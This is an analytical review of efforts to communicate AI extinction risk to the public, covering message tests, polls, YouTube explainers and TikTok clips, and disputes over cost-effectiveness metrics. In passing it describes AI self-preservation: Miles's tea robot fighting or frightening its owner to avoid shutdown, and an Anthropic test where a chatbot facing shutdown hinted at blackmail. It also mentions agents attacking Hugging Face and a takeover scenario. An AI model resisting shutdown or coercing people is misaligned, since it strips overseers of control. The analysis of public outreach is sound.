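Another proposed reason is that people have a poor intuition for exponential growth. The AI Policy Institute's report cites an estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If AI can do one-hour tasks today, five doublings would bring that to 2⁵ = 32 hours in just under three years. Someone who adds an hour every seven months would expect six hours. This mistake could easily make people think that dangerous AI is far away, but the message test didn't measure it, because nobody had to extrapolate anything. The mistake should also make people too relaxed about losing their jobs to AI, yet jobs came first in the test.

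The remaining reason, the lack of a personal reference point, fits the results best. Most people have a job or know a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Search data also support this explanation. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped when news of Raine's death broke in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement, although people who had read about the statement may have searched for other terms.

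Messages seem to appeal to people who can picture the harm happening to someone, even if not to themselves. People without children ranked the messages about children second. Respondents over 65, most of whom have retired, were among the keenest on the jobs messages. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79% of Americans were concerned about AI leaving fewer openings for young people entering work, but only 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year.

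Two experiments from 2026 tried to create a personal connection. *The As-If Machine* used AI to help people imagine how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives. The results fit the idea that making a risk feel closer changes what people support, but the researchers measured closeness and the outcome at the same time, so they can't say that one caused the other. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, a preregistered experiment, American parents read AI-written letters about climate change. A letter written as if from their own future child had no meaningfully greater impact than one from an unspecified person in the future.

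A simpler explanation is that many people find extinction by AI hard to believe, though the message test can't distinguish this from the other three explanations. In that case, the message would need better evidence, rather than the different subject that a fear of death would call for.

### Urbanites and Guardians

Seismic also looked for people who would be easy to mobilise. In the five-country survey, respondents placed themselves between the two statements in each of 15 opposing pairs about AI and the world. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together into fewer scales, then used a clustering program to sort people with similar positions into 20 segments. They picked five segments that combined concern about AI, or a job exposed to it, with a habit of civic action. The paper concentrates on two of them.

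Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* names five audience segments: Tech-Positive Urbanites, World Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. Tech-Positive Urbanites are highly educated and go to protests more than most people. They use AI a lot and trust it more than average, but they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. World Guardians are a little older and better off, lean socially progressive and watch traditional television news. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs and worry more about society and future generations. Sixty percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any segment.

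Seismic estimates that there are 20.2 million Urbanites and 31.2 million Guardians in the five countries, or about 4% and 6.5% of their roughly 480 million adults. That is more than enough people for a political campaign, but both segments follow the news closely, so they are the most likely to have heard about AI risk already. Targeting them can prompt more action from an informed minority, but it does little to inform casual users who see the news once a week.

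The paper breaks down the October scores by demographic group, not by segment, so it is also unclear which messages each segment would prefer. The Guardians could be an exception to the advice about jobs, because they don't expect to lose theirs and already think of AI as adding to other threats to humanity, such as war.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics such as Emily Bender object instead that the warnings distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read headlines about AI's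 benefits.

People were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, which agrees with Seismic's ranking. But the catastrophic headlines made them more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants could express both concerns because Hoes and Gilardi didn't use MaxDiff, which forces a choice. The result also casts some doubt on the claim that people shut out talk of extinction, since a headline was enough to raise their concern.

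*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the result as support for a general rule that one worry about AI tends to increase another. This goes somewhat further than the experiments, because survey participants can worry more without giving anything up, while a parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show whether institutions neglect present harms.

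### Does support carry over from jobs to extinction?

Seismic's strategy depends on turning people's concerns about jobs or children into support for broader action on AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one political cause. They argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also help against more dangerous systems. They admit that this anger could just as easily lead only to age limits on chatbots.

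Jobs look like a harder case than suicides. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still put millions of people out of work, so the remedies for unemployment may have nothing to do with keeping AI under control. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, tested a political advert promising that people who lose their jobs to AI will get a new job, free health care and protection from losing their home. None of these measures would require a company to test a model. The advert also claims that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of American jobs within five years. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a Washington think tank usually friendly to the technology industry, says this number has no credible basis, and Blue Rose's slides give no source for it.

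The advert was one of more than a thousand videos that Blue Rose tested in survey experiments. Populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Survey experiments are a better method than ranking slogans because they measure a change in people's answers, but support for Democrats is a poor measure of whether people understand or care about AI risk.

How much the carry-over problem matters depends on a campaign's aim. A campaign to get safety testing into law may not need voters to believe that AI could cause extinction. But if the aim is for people to know that they might die, a campaign about jobs doesn't tell them, however popular it is. A message that came last in a test about petitions might still tell them effectively. Unprompted awareness of the risk also kept rising after the paper came out, though probably more because of events than slogans.

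### What message tests found in 2026

Engagious, an American research firm, came closest to testing Seismic's strategy as a whole. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they follow a script, so researchers can see which sentences they like. The script began with present harms, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then covered catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

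In July, participants supported the proposals, which included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But the part about catastrophe did not persuade conservatives. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which only the liberals found fairly convincing.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Participants now took the catastrophic risks seriously, and many were horrified. Engagious had expected that starting with everyday concerns would be enough to make catastrophe believable, but concluded that the messages also needed a real incident.

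Engagious's results contradict Seismic's on two points. People did engage with catastrophic risk once they had a reason to believe in it, and one script worked for both sexes and both political sides. The evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would give, because Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds. These changes included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have helped. Participants responded by naming films, including *2001* and *The Terminator*, but still took the incident seriously.

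The British study *UK Compass* used dials to test five policy messages. The strongest ones made clear who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. A message about extinction can do all of this as easily as one about jobs.

Opinion polls from 2026 also make extinction look less hopeless as a subject, although they don't test messages:

- In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, so this is probably too high. When the same survey asked whether they supported or opposed particular safety measures, support was between 59% and 71%.
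- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a September survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

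The last result suggests that people misusing AI is an easier introduction to the subject than a machine takeover. Engagious's script used that order, covering people who use AI to cause catastrophes or seize power before it covered AI as a threat by itself. But a script only helps if it reaches people, and most of the August participants had never heard of the Hugging Face attack until Engagious told them about it.

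## Long YouTube explainers: Robert Miles and the AI 2027 video

An argument with several steps takes time to explain, and YouTube is one of the few places where people will sometimes listen to a stranger for half an hour. Robert Miles, a British YouTuber, has been explaining AI safety there for about ten years. His audience is modest, but some of his viewers now work in the field. In July 2025, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours released its first long video about AI, which had almost nine million views by December. Hardly anything is known about what those viewers took from it.

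### A robot that wants to make tea

Miles started out as a guest on Computerphile, a British channel about computer science. One of his best-known videos there, from 2017, is about a robot whose only goal is to make tea. It is about to crush a baby on its way to the kettle, so its owner reaches for the off switch. The robot fights him off because it can't make tea if it is switched off. Miles then considers the obvious fixes. If the robot values being off as much as making tea, it immediately presses the switch itself, since that is easier than making tea. If only the owner can reach the switch, the robot has a reason to frighten him into pressing it.

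Miles started his own channel the same year and has mostly used it to explain research papers and ideas like this one, talking to the camera. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Marcus Abramovitch (2025) tried to estimate how much that channel and others achieve for their money. He took the views and length of each video from YouTube and assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of it, which gave Miles 31.6 million viewer-minutes. The total would be 24 million at 25% and 48 million at 50%. The 33% assumption has some support from another channel, AI Species. Abramovitch had guessed 50% for that channel until its owner, Drew Spartz, told him that 30–35% was more realistic and sent him the data.

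The cost estimate is rougher. Abramovitch found about $300,000 in grants to Miles over three years and assumed $100,000 a year for all ten years, or $1 million, which gives about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. This probably understates Miles's cost-effectiveness, because the ten years seem to include the time before he had his own channel, while the viewing total leaves out Computerphile.

### Fifty people, mostly in San Francisco

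Abramovitch also asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety at least partly because of his videos. This surprised Abramovitch, who had seen the view counts, so he gave Miles's viewers a much higher weight in his quality-adjusted viewer-minute, which multiplies viewing time by judgements about the audience and the message.

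Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 people over three days at Mox, a workspace and events venue in San Francisco, or at a social evening called Taco Tuesday. He messaged the other four, who were acquaintances in AI safety. He acknowledges that this skews the sample towards San Francisco and the AI safety field. One commenter objected that Miles had been practically the only person making such videos by himself for about eight years, so people might name him first simply because he was there first.

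The three careers are harder to dismiss. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people work in AI safety and the poll sampled them fairly. Three in 50 is 6%, which would be 120 people at about $8,300 each. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 1% to 17%, which would put the cost per person between $3,000 and $50,000. Many funders would pay that for a researcher, though some of the 120 would have found the field without Miles.

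None of this is strong evidence about the general public. People who watched a video about the tea robot and soon forgot it don't spend time at Mox. Insiders would give the same answers about a channel that turned one viewer in 10,000 into a researcher and bored the rest as they would about one that also convinced half its audience. Telling the two apart would take a survey of viewers, including those who never pursued the subject further.

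### How people first heard

Video looks less important in a larger survey of people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6% of respondents had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 13.5% from 80,000 Hours, and 13.1% from a book, article or blog post. In the 2024 round, these shares were 17.9%, 15.8% and 12.7%.

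Podcasts came well behind, at 8.3% of men and 4.4% of women in 2024. Only 2% of men and 0.4% of women named a video other than a TED talk. Half of the 136 people who named a podcast had heard of the movement on Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. Few people named fiction. Of the 111 people who named a book, about five chose *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan novel, though others mentioned it after choosing the discussion site LessWrong.

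The survey probably understates video. If someone watches Miles and then tells a friend about effective altruism, the friend will answer "personal contact". The 2024 round also predates the 80,000 Hours channel. Hearing of effective altruism is also different from hearing of existential risk, and about 60% of the members who now prioritise humanity's long-term future used to put another cause first. The result for 80,000 Hours is also biased, because the organisation sent 18.5% of respondents to the survey. Without them, its share falls from 15.8% to 11.5%.

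Still, if videos had been recruiting large numbers of people by 2024, more than 2% of men should have named one. Miles may have been unusually good at recruiting people, or his viewers may be overrepresented at Taco Tuesday.

### Nine million views and nine minutes each

80,000 Hours based its first long video on *AI 2027*, a story that already had a following. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, had published it in April 2025, and nearly a million people visited the story's web page in the first few weeks. *AI 2027* describes how AI companies automate their own research and build a superintelligence. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other a few people end up with unprecedented power.

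The video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, retells the scenario on the channel AI in Context. Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents it, and Phoebe Brooks, who has a background in film, produced and edited it. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. According to a comment on the launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* (2025), the video had 178,000 views by its third day.

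The next video came out on October 2. It covers the episode in July 2025 when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" on X. The team published figures for both videos in December 2025:

| | AI 2027 video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Minutes per view (calculated) | 9.4 | 9.3 |
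| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The minutes per view come from dividing the watch time by the views. For the AI 2027 video,

1,400,000 × 60 / 8,900,000 ≈ 9.4 minutes.

People watched a larger share of the Grok video (35%) than of the AI 2027 video (29%), but the Grok figures are not quite consistent. A commenter put the average viewing time at about 10 minutes for the AI 2027 video and 13.5 minutes for the Grok video, which implies lengths of roughly 34 and 39 minutes. For the AI 2027 video, that is close to the result above. But 2.7 million views of the Grok video at 13.5 minutes each would total about 607,000 watch hours, not 419,000, so it is unclear whether people watched the Grok video for longer or for about the same time.

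The costs are approximate. Nobody recorded staff time for the Grok video, so the team assumed the same 450 hours as before, and dividing its cost by its watch hours gives $0.42 rather than $0.39. Abramovitch had put the AI 2027 video at $126,000 a few months earlier, because he had a lower figure for staff time. It was cheap on either estimate. People watched 84 million minutes of it, or about 525 minutes per dollar. That total is more than two and a half times Abramovitch's estimate for everything on Miles's channel, and nearly eight times the total for *The AI Doc* in American cinemas.

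Viewers watched an average of 29% of the video, so at most about 2.6 million views can have run to the end, and only if everyone else left immediately. The scenario's two endings come last, so someone who stayed for nine minutes may know that AI could soon speed up its own development without having heard how that leads to extinction.

### Why the video spread

The makers say the video succeeded partly because it tells a story, so people want to know what happens next. They also credit its film-like look, which was partly luck, because they had been aiming for something more like an ordinary explainer. Their other reasons are the opening, Floyd's manner, the serious researchers the video cites, and an ending with some emotional weight.

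80,000 Hours also promoted the video in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), which it sent to more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers, asking them to help bring the wider public into the conversation. Many early viewers came from that list. YouTube then recommended the video to others, and the share of people who clicked on it when they saw it went up. The team infers that these later viewers liked the video more than the early ones did. They weren't necessarily newer to the subject, since YouTube may have recommended the video to more people who already watch videos about AI.

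*How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* (2026) describes how the team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after launch. YouTube shows different versions to different viewers and reports which does best. The results usually settle after about six hours, and somebody on the team checks them almost continuously for the first few days. The team made at least two of the channel's three winning thumbnails after the videos came out. The one time the team tried to pick winners before launch, using paid advertisements, the results did not predict well how the thumbnails later performed.

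A better thumbnail raises the chance of a click, one of the two numbers in YouTube's formula for expected watch time, without changing the video. A better title can do the same, and the effect can be large. Spartz gave an example in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). His video covered a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot that faced being switched off hinted that it might blackmail someone. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and then reached 10 million views. "Murder" may have been fair to the paper, but many more people see a title than watch the video, and those who don't watch get only the title.

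The Grok video had nearly all of these things, so it is hard to say which of them mattered. It had the same presenter and producer, more money and a higher click-through rate, but got 30% as many views as the AI 2027 video. The team suspects that people shared it less. Traffic from outside YouTube made up 4% of the AI 2027 video's views (about 356,000) and 1.1% of the Grok video's (about 30,000). That difference is too small to directly explain a gap of 6.2 million views, though early sharing may have helped YouTube find an audience. YouTube may instead have shown the Grok video to a narrower and keener group, which would have raised its rates.

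Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, urged his followers to watch the Grok video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. The team found no obvious increase in views, although many commenters said they had subscribed because of him.

The team thinks the video's subject was probably a major factor in its success. The BBC World Service also had an outlier success with a video on AI 2027, and the physics YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan got 8.1 times her usual views with one. If the subject was a major factor, many of the 8.9 million views came from people who would have run into the scenario elsewhere. But most popular videos about AI are nothing like the videos on AI 2027. *Memes > Doom* (2026), an analysis of 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos, found that they focus on immediate, personal matters and adopt AI more than they resist it.

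### Story or argument?

80,000 Hours deliberately chose a story. *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* says that a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would probably depend more on viewers already trusting its makers. A commenter had the opposite intuition, that viewers need more trust to accept a claim about what will happen in 2027 than a model with stated assumptions, because they can check each step of the model.

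Matt Reardon similarly criticized the video for not making an argument. Another critic showed it to acquaintances, who dismissed it as more AI hype and doom. Many YouTube commenters called it speculative or alarmist, and some said that language models only predict text and could never become superintelligent, an objection that has become less plausible since. These complaints come from a minority, since 97.3% of the people who rated the video gave it a thumbs up. But people who are bored or unconvinced mostly leave without rating it.

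The makers are probably right about what gets people to watch, and Reardon is probably right about what viewers can learn. Viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* came out more worried and less convinced because they couldn't tell which parts to believe, and a dated scenario risks the same reaction. A viewer who finds one step silly can't easily go on believing the rest. Miles's tea robot suggests that a video can both attract viewers and teach them. It is also a story, but viewers don't have to believe that such a robot will exist, only that each repair fails for the reason he gives.

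The team came to accept part of this. In early 2026 it released a third video, based on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it wanted to go through the whole argument at least once. The video adapts the book's central fictional scenario and says where the team disagrees with the book. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, and the video also features a member of Congress and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. One early viewer thought it might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether anybody had tested it on one. Another liked it but couldn't understand why the AI in the story acted as it did.

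80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), a job advertisement from May, says all three videos have passed a million views. Koehler (2026) reports more than 10 million views for the AI 2027 video and more than 3 million for the Grok video. The third video was only a few months old and the subjects differ, so these counts don't establish that views fall as the share of argument rises.

### What an hour of watching is worth

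In their December review, the makers say they lack good data on who watches their videos and whether the videos change what people do. They call this the biggest open question for their team. They also want viewers to act on what they have learned, but aren't sure what to ask them to do.

They guess that an hour of video viewing is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people the organisation is looking for, and they probably pay less attention, but most of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise.

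In 2024 people spent about 579,000 hours on everything 80,000 Hours offered. At 1/3, the AI 2027 video's 1.4 million hours are worth 467,000 hours of reading, about 80% of that total. At 1/300, they are worth 4,700 hours, or less than 1%. The cost of the equivalent of one reading hour changes just as much:

| | At 1/3 | At 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 video | $0.33 | $33 |
| Grok video | $1.17 | $117 |

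Dividing the organisation's total 2024 spending by those 579,000 hours gives an average of about $18 an hour. The AI 2027 video beats that average if an hour of watching it is worth more than about 1/164 of an hour of reading, and the Grok video does if the figure is above 1/46. The team argues that the videos would compare well with other programmes it considers worthwhile even if the figure were 1/300. That could be true for the AI 2027 video, because the average includes some expensive programmes, but it is unlikely for the Grok video.

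The range also reflects the aims of a careers organisation, which wants to reach people who might change jobs. Somebody who mainly wants the public to know about the risk should care less about whether viewers could become researchers and more about whether the argument is new to them. By that standard, an hour of a newcomer's time on YouTube could be worth more than an hour of a regular reader's.

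Careers advice is an awkward next step for a mass audience. One reader of the launch post followed the video's links to the 80,000 Hours job board and found that three of the top five jobs were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others objected to sending viewers to work for AI companies right after showing them a film about those companies destroying the world. 80,000 Hours replied that it doesn't post roles at these companies that advance capabilities, and that it thinks the ones it does post can contribute to safety. Another commenter was left feeling that nothing could be done, and pointed out that many students who watch YouTube will not graduate until after 2027. For the third video, the team built a new page to make the next steps clearer.

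The results published since then are mostly about reach. The Webby Awards' *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* (2026) lists the Grok video as the public's choice for documentary storytelling. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that the video team doubled its staff, but not whether the videos changed viewers' opinions. 80,000 Hours does measure outcomes for its job board, to which the same update traces about 181 job placements based on a survey of 91 employers.

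For a basic test, paying 1,000 people $12 an hour to watch a 34-minute video would cost about $6,800, or 4% of what the AI 2027 video cost to make. Half of them could watch something unrelated, and a second survey a month later would show how much of any effect had lasted. One useful question comes from Kestin and Soares, who asked their Harvard audience how confident they were in their estimates of the risk. People who had heard only a little about the subject gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Asking the same question here would show whether a dramatised forecast makes newcomers surer that the danger is real or only frightens them more.

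## Podcast clips on TikTok and the dispute over what short videos achieve

The 80,000 Hours video on *AI 2027* runs for more than half an hour. Michaël Trazzi, a former machine learning engineer who had directed a documentary about a Californian AI bill, tried to reach people with much shorter videos. On June 15, 2025, he began posting a *short-form clip* (a video of roughly three minutes or less that plays in a continuous feed) on TikTok almost every day. The clips got millions of views, and people then argued publicly about what those views had achieved.

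### What the clips contained

Trazzi started with footage he had filmed himself. When it ran out, he posted clips from other people's interviews and podcasts, which reached far more people. He asked for $2,000 a week in *grow an ai safety tiktok channel to reach tens of millions of people*, an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. He said that each day he spent five or six hours looking for good passages and two or three editing, then posted the best one to three clips. His request works out to roughly $100 to $300 a clip.

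Few of the most popular clips were about losing control of AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, got 600,000 views for saying that people's ChatGPT conversations would not stay private in a lawsuit. Tristan Harris got 176,000 for describing Anthropic's blackmail test, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, got 55,000 for explaining how AI could speed up its own development. In August a clip of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, reached 1.2 million views. A clip of Yudkowsky saying that nobody would solve the problem in the next couple of years got 68,000. Trazzi had planned for this, hoping that people who liked a general clip about AI would then see the more alarming ones.

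In the first four weeks of funding, the clips got 5 million views on TikTok and YouTube combined. At a cost of $8,000, that is $1.60 per thousand views, compared with the $5 to $15 that Trazzi thought TikTok adverts would cost. But the Schmidt clip accounted for nearly half of the views in the first two of those weeks, so the cost per view would be much higher in a month without such a hit.

Other people's short videos show the same pattern. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026, where nearly 60 people had to post a short video every day. Most of them never had a hit, and the big hit about AI, which got more than 6 million views, debunked false claims about how much water data centres use. According to *Memes > Doom*, existential risk makes up 8% of the critical content about AI on TikTok and YouTube. There is about three times as much content that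 embraces AI, so existential risk makes up only around 2% of the total. Like Trazzi's videos, many of the popular ones on existential risk show a well-known figure, such as Geoffrey Hinton, giving an opinion.

### A price for a minute of attention

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen included Trazzi's clips in a ranking of AI safety channels. Neither was a neutral judge. Chen helps run Manifund, and he wrote in the newsletter version of the ranking, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, that AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects. He had also given Trazzi a small sum. Abramovitch, who gives out grants through Manifund, had refused to fund Trazzi and had told him that paying $100,000 a year for reposted clips showed that spending had become excessive.

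Their post, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, measures each channel in *quality-adjusted viewer-minutes* (QAVM) per dollar:

QAVM per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) / cost

The first three terms give the viewer-minutes, and the other three are weights that somebody has to choose:

- Qa is the value of the audience, where 1 is a person picked at random from the whole world. Abramovitch considered using income as a guide, which would give the average American about 7.
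- Qf is fidelity, or how much a minute of the video conveys compared with an average minute of Robert Miles.
- Qm is how well the message matches what the person doing the scoring wants people to hear. It runs from 1 for the ideal message to −1 for its opposite.

Abramovitch's weights multiply to 12 for Miles and 0.1 for Trazzi's TikTok clips, so one minute of watching Miles counts as much as two hours of watching the clips.

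Good channels achieved 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar. The best results came from two channels that earn money, AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that a dollar would buy 10 viewer-minutes if spent paying people the average world income to watch, and about 8 if spent promoting a video on YouTube. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* soon used the ranking to pitch a training programme, on the grounds that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes, with no adjustment for quality.

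### From 18 to 389, and back to 160

Trazzi replied the next day that the post's numbers for him were badly wrong. The post listed 18 for his TikTok clips, and he got 389 with his corrections. He called both figures QAVM per dollar, but he later compared the same 18 with plain viewer-minutes per dollar, so neither figure seems to include the quality weights.

The corrected figure is 21.6 times the original. A factor of 3 comes from cost, because Trazzi had worked for only four weeks on the grant and so lowered the cost used in the calculation from $24,000 to $8,000. The remaining factor of 7.2 comes from viewing time. The original figure implies 432,000 minutes (18 × 24,000), and the corrected one implies 3.1 million (389 × 8,000).

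Abramovitch asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes, but Trazzi was away from his computer and sent view counts instead. Abramovitch then multiplied the views by an assumed clip length and share watched. Michael Dickens, another commenter, calculated from the post's spreadsheet that the clips had 217 views per dollar, or about 5.2 million views in total. The original estimate therefore assumed about five seconds of watching per view, which would be right if people watched a third of a 15-second clip. But six of Trazzi's ten most-viewed clips were longer than a minute. Trazzi later added up 4.15 million minutes for the whole summer, or about 48 seconds per view.

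Abramovitch rejected the lower cost. He had counted unpaid time as a cost for every channel, because otherwise creators could look cheap by not paying themselves for a while. Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, which comes to $26,000 at $2,000 a week. Trazzi accepted this and calculated a figure of 160.

| | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | With Abramovitch's weights (0.1) | With Trazzi's weights (1.0) |
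|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.43 million | $24,000 | 18 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Only the cost changed | 0.43 million | $8,000 | 54 | 5.4 | 54 |
| Cost and minutes changed | 3.1 million | $8,000 | 389 | 39 | 389 |
| Whole summer, unpaid time included | 4.15 million | $26,000 | 160 | 16 | 160 |

Trazzi was right about the minutes, and Abramovitch was right about the cost, because anyone starting a similar channel would also have to pay for the weeks before it took off. Abramovitch also said he could get four or five times the impact for the money by hiring students or people in poorer countries. If so, the same clips would yield 640 to 800 minutes per dollar, which is a reason to question Trazzi's salary but makes clips look like good value. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, doubted that cheaper hires could do the work, because getting any traction usually takes years.

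The weights matter as much as the mistake about minutes, and they are harder to correct. Abramovitch gave the clips 2 for audience, 0.1 for fidelity and, working back from the total, about 0.5 for the message. Trazzi used 3 × 0.45 × 0.75, or about 1.0. With Trazzi's weights, his clips score about as well as a good YouTube channel. With Abramovitch's, they score worse than a Super Bowl advert, which the post puts at 24. However, the post doesn't lower the advert's score for fidelity, and a 30-second advert between plays would presumably rate poorly on that measure.

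Trazzi first gave his clips a fidelity score of 0.9. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had helped fund them, found it hard to imagine anything on TikTok deserving a score that high. Trazzi then noticed that Abramovitch had given a serious two-hour podcast only 0.5, and halved his own figure to match. This also halved his overall score, without any new information about the clips.

Trazzi did have data on his audience. More than half of his TikTok viewers lived in rich countries, 88% were over 25 and 61% were over 35. These figures support a higher audience weight under Abramovitch's criteria, but they also undermine part of Trazzi's original case, that clips would reach young people whom long videos miss.

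Other entries in the ranking had errors of a similar size. The ranking gave Robert Miles 32 minutes per dollar, but he reported 46 million minutes on his own channel and estimated another 97 million for his Computerphile videos. Those totals raise his figure to about 140 at the original cost, or 480 if only his grants count. The entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast used all 17 million views on the Institute's channel, most of which came from *Slaughterbots* and films about nuclear war. Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast. Because three of the ten entries are in this much doubt, the order of the channels means little.

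### Is a minute the right thing to count?

Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute somebody watches matters much less than the first. He ranked the channels again by views per dollar, and Trazzi's clips came first with 217, ahead of 36 for the AI 2027 video's channel and 7 for Miles. When he combined views and minutes, using watch-time figures that Trazzi says were far too low, the clips came fifth. The finding that short clips are poor value therefore depends heavily on counting minutes.

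Abramovitch's own intuitions seem to conflict. When another commenter asked whether he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction or 4 million watch an hour-long one, he thought he might prefer the short video, but would choose the long one if 5 or 6 million people watched it. This implies that he values 200 million minutes of the short video as much as somewhere between 240 and 360 million minutes of the long one, so he values each minute of the short video more. Yet his fidelity weights make a minute of Trazzi's clips worth a fifth of a minute of podcast. He could reply that a purpose-made introduction is better than an excerpt, as he told Trazzi that clips of podcasts don't "do a great job of getting a message across".

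The formula also doesn't account for whether viewers have heard the idea before. One commenter argued that anyone who watches half an hour on AI risk is probably already convinced, while a TikTok clip may be the only thing a person ever sees on the subject. He would rather have 20 million views of 25 seconds than 500,000 views of half an hour, even though the longer views add up to almost twice as many minutes.

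Most people who see a clip don't hear the argument in it. The Schmidt clip eventually had 1.4 million views on TikTok, but only 18% of viewers were still watching at the halfway point, and between 10% and 16% reached the end, depending on which TikTok figure is used. Those who stayed heard about AI agents and AI that improves itself, but not a case that everyone might die. Trazzi responds that nobody understands the argument from one video anyway. About 11,000 people, or 0.8% of views, followed him after the Schmidt clip, and TikTok would show them more clips. Nobody has published data on how many of them later saw one about extinction.

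### Whether short-form viewers act

Spartz had decided against making short videos because their creators are known for having very little influence over their audiences. They can't get people to buy a product, he wrote, "let alone join a protest". As evidence he pointed to advertising, where a view of a short video earns 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long one. But people watched the AI 2027 video for 9.4 minutes on average and Trazzi's clips for 48 seconds, a ratio of about 12. Per minute watched, advertisers would therefore pay between slightly less and about eight times more for the long video, which is consistent with Spartz's claim but also with no difference.

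Trazzi's clips can't settle the dispute, because he didn't ask viewers to do anything. He left out appeals on purpose, since people swipe away when they hear one and TikTok then shows the clip to fewer people. Asking for action therefore seems to reduce a clip's reach considerably. About 0.5% of viewers looked at his profile, which at first had no link to click.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposed measuring a video's impact by the share of viewers who do what it asks, instead of by minutes watched. His best example was a YouTube video by Siliconversations, made to get people to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or 2.5%. This is good evidence for asking clearly, but the video wasn't a TikTok clip. Trazzi also thought that counting actions could be short-sighted, because a career change may take years and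 start with a video that asked for nothing. In *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*, Singh (2026) reports that Trazzi has since organised a protest of more than 200 people outside three AI companies.

A commenter who makes interactive training films objected to the whole ranking, arguing that because YouTube sells advertising, it records whether people saw something and not whether they understood it. He said a truthful title would have mentioned cost per view instead of cost-effectiveness. His own films stop to ask the audience questions. At the start of one workshop on AI, about 10% of participants thought the technology would matter as much as the evolution of humans, and by the end about 40% did. He had no comparison group, asked both times within the same session, and measured opinion more than understanding, but nobody has even this much information about the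 people who watched the clips.

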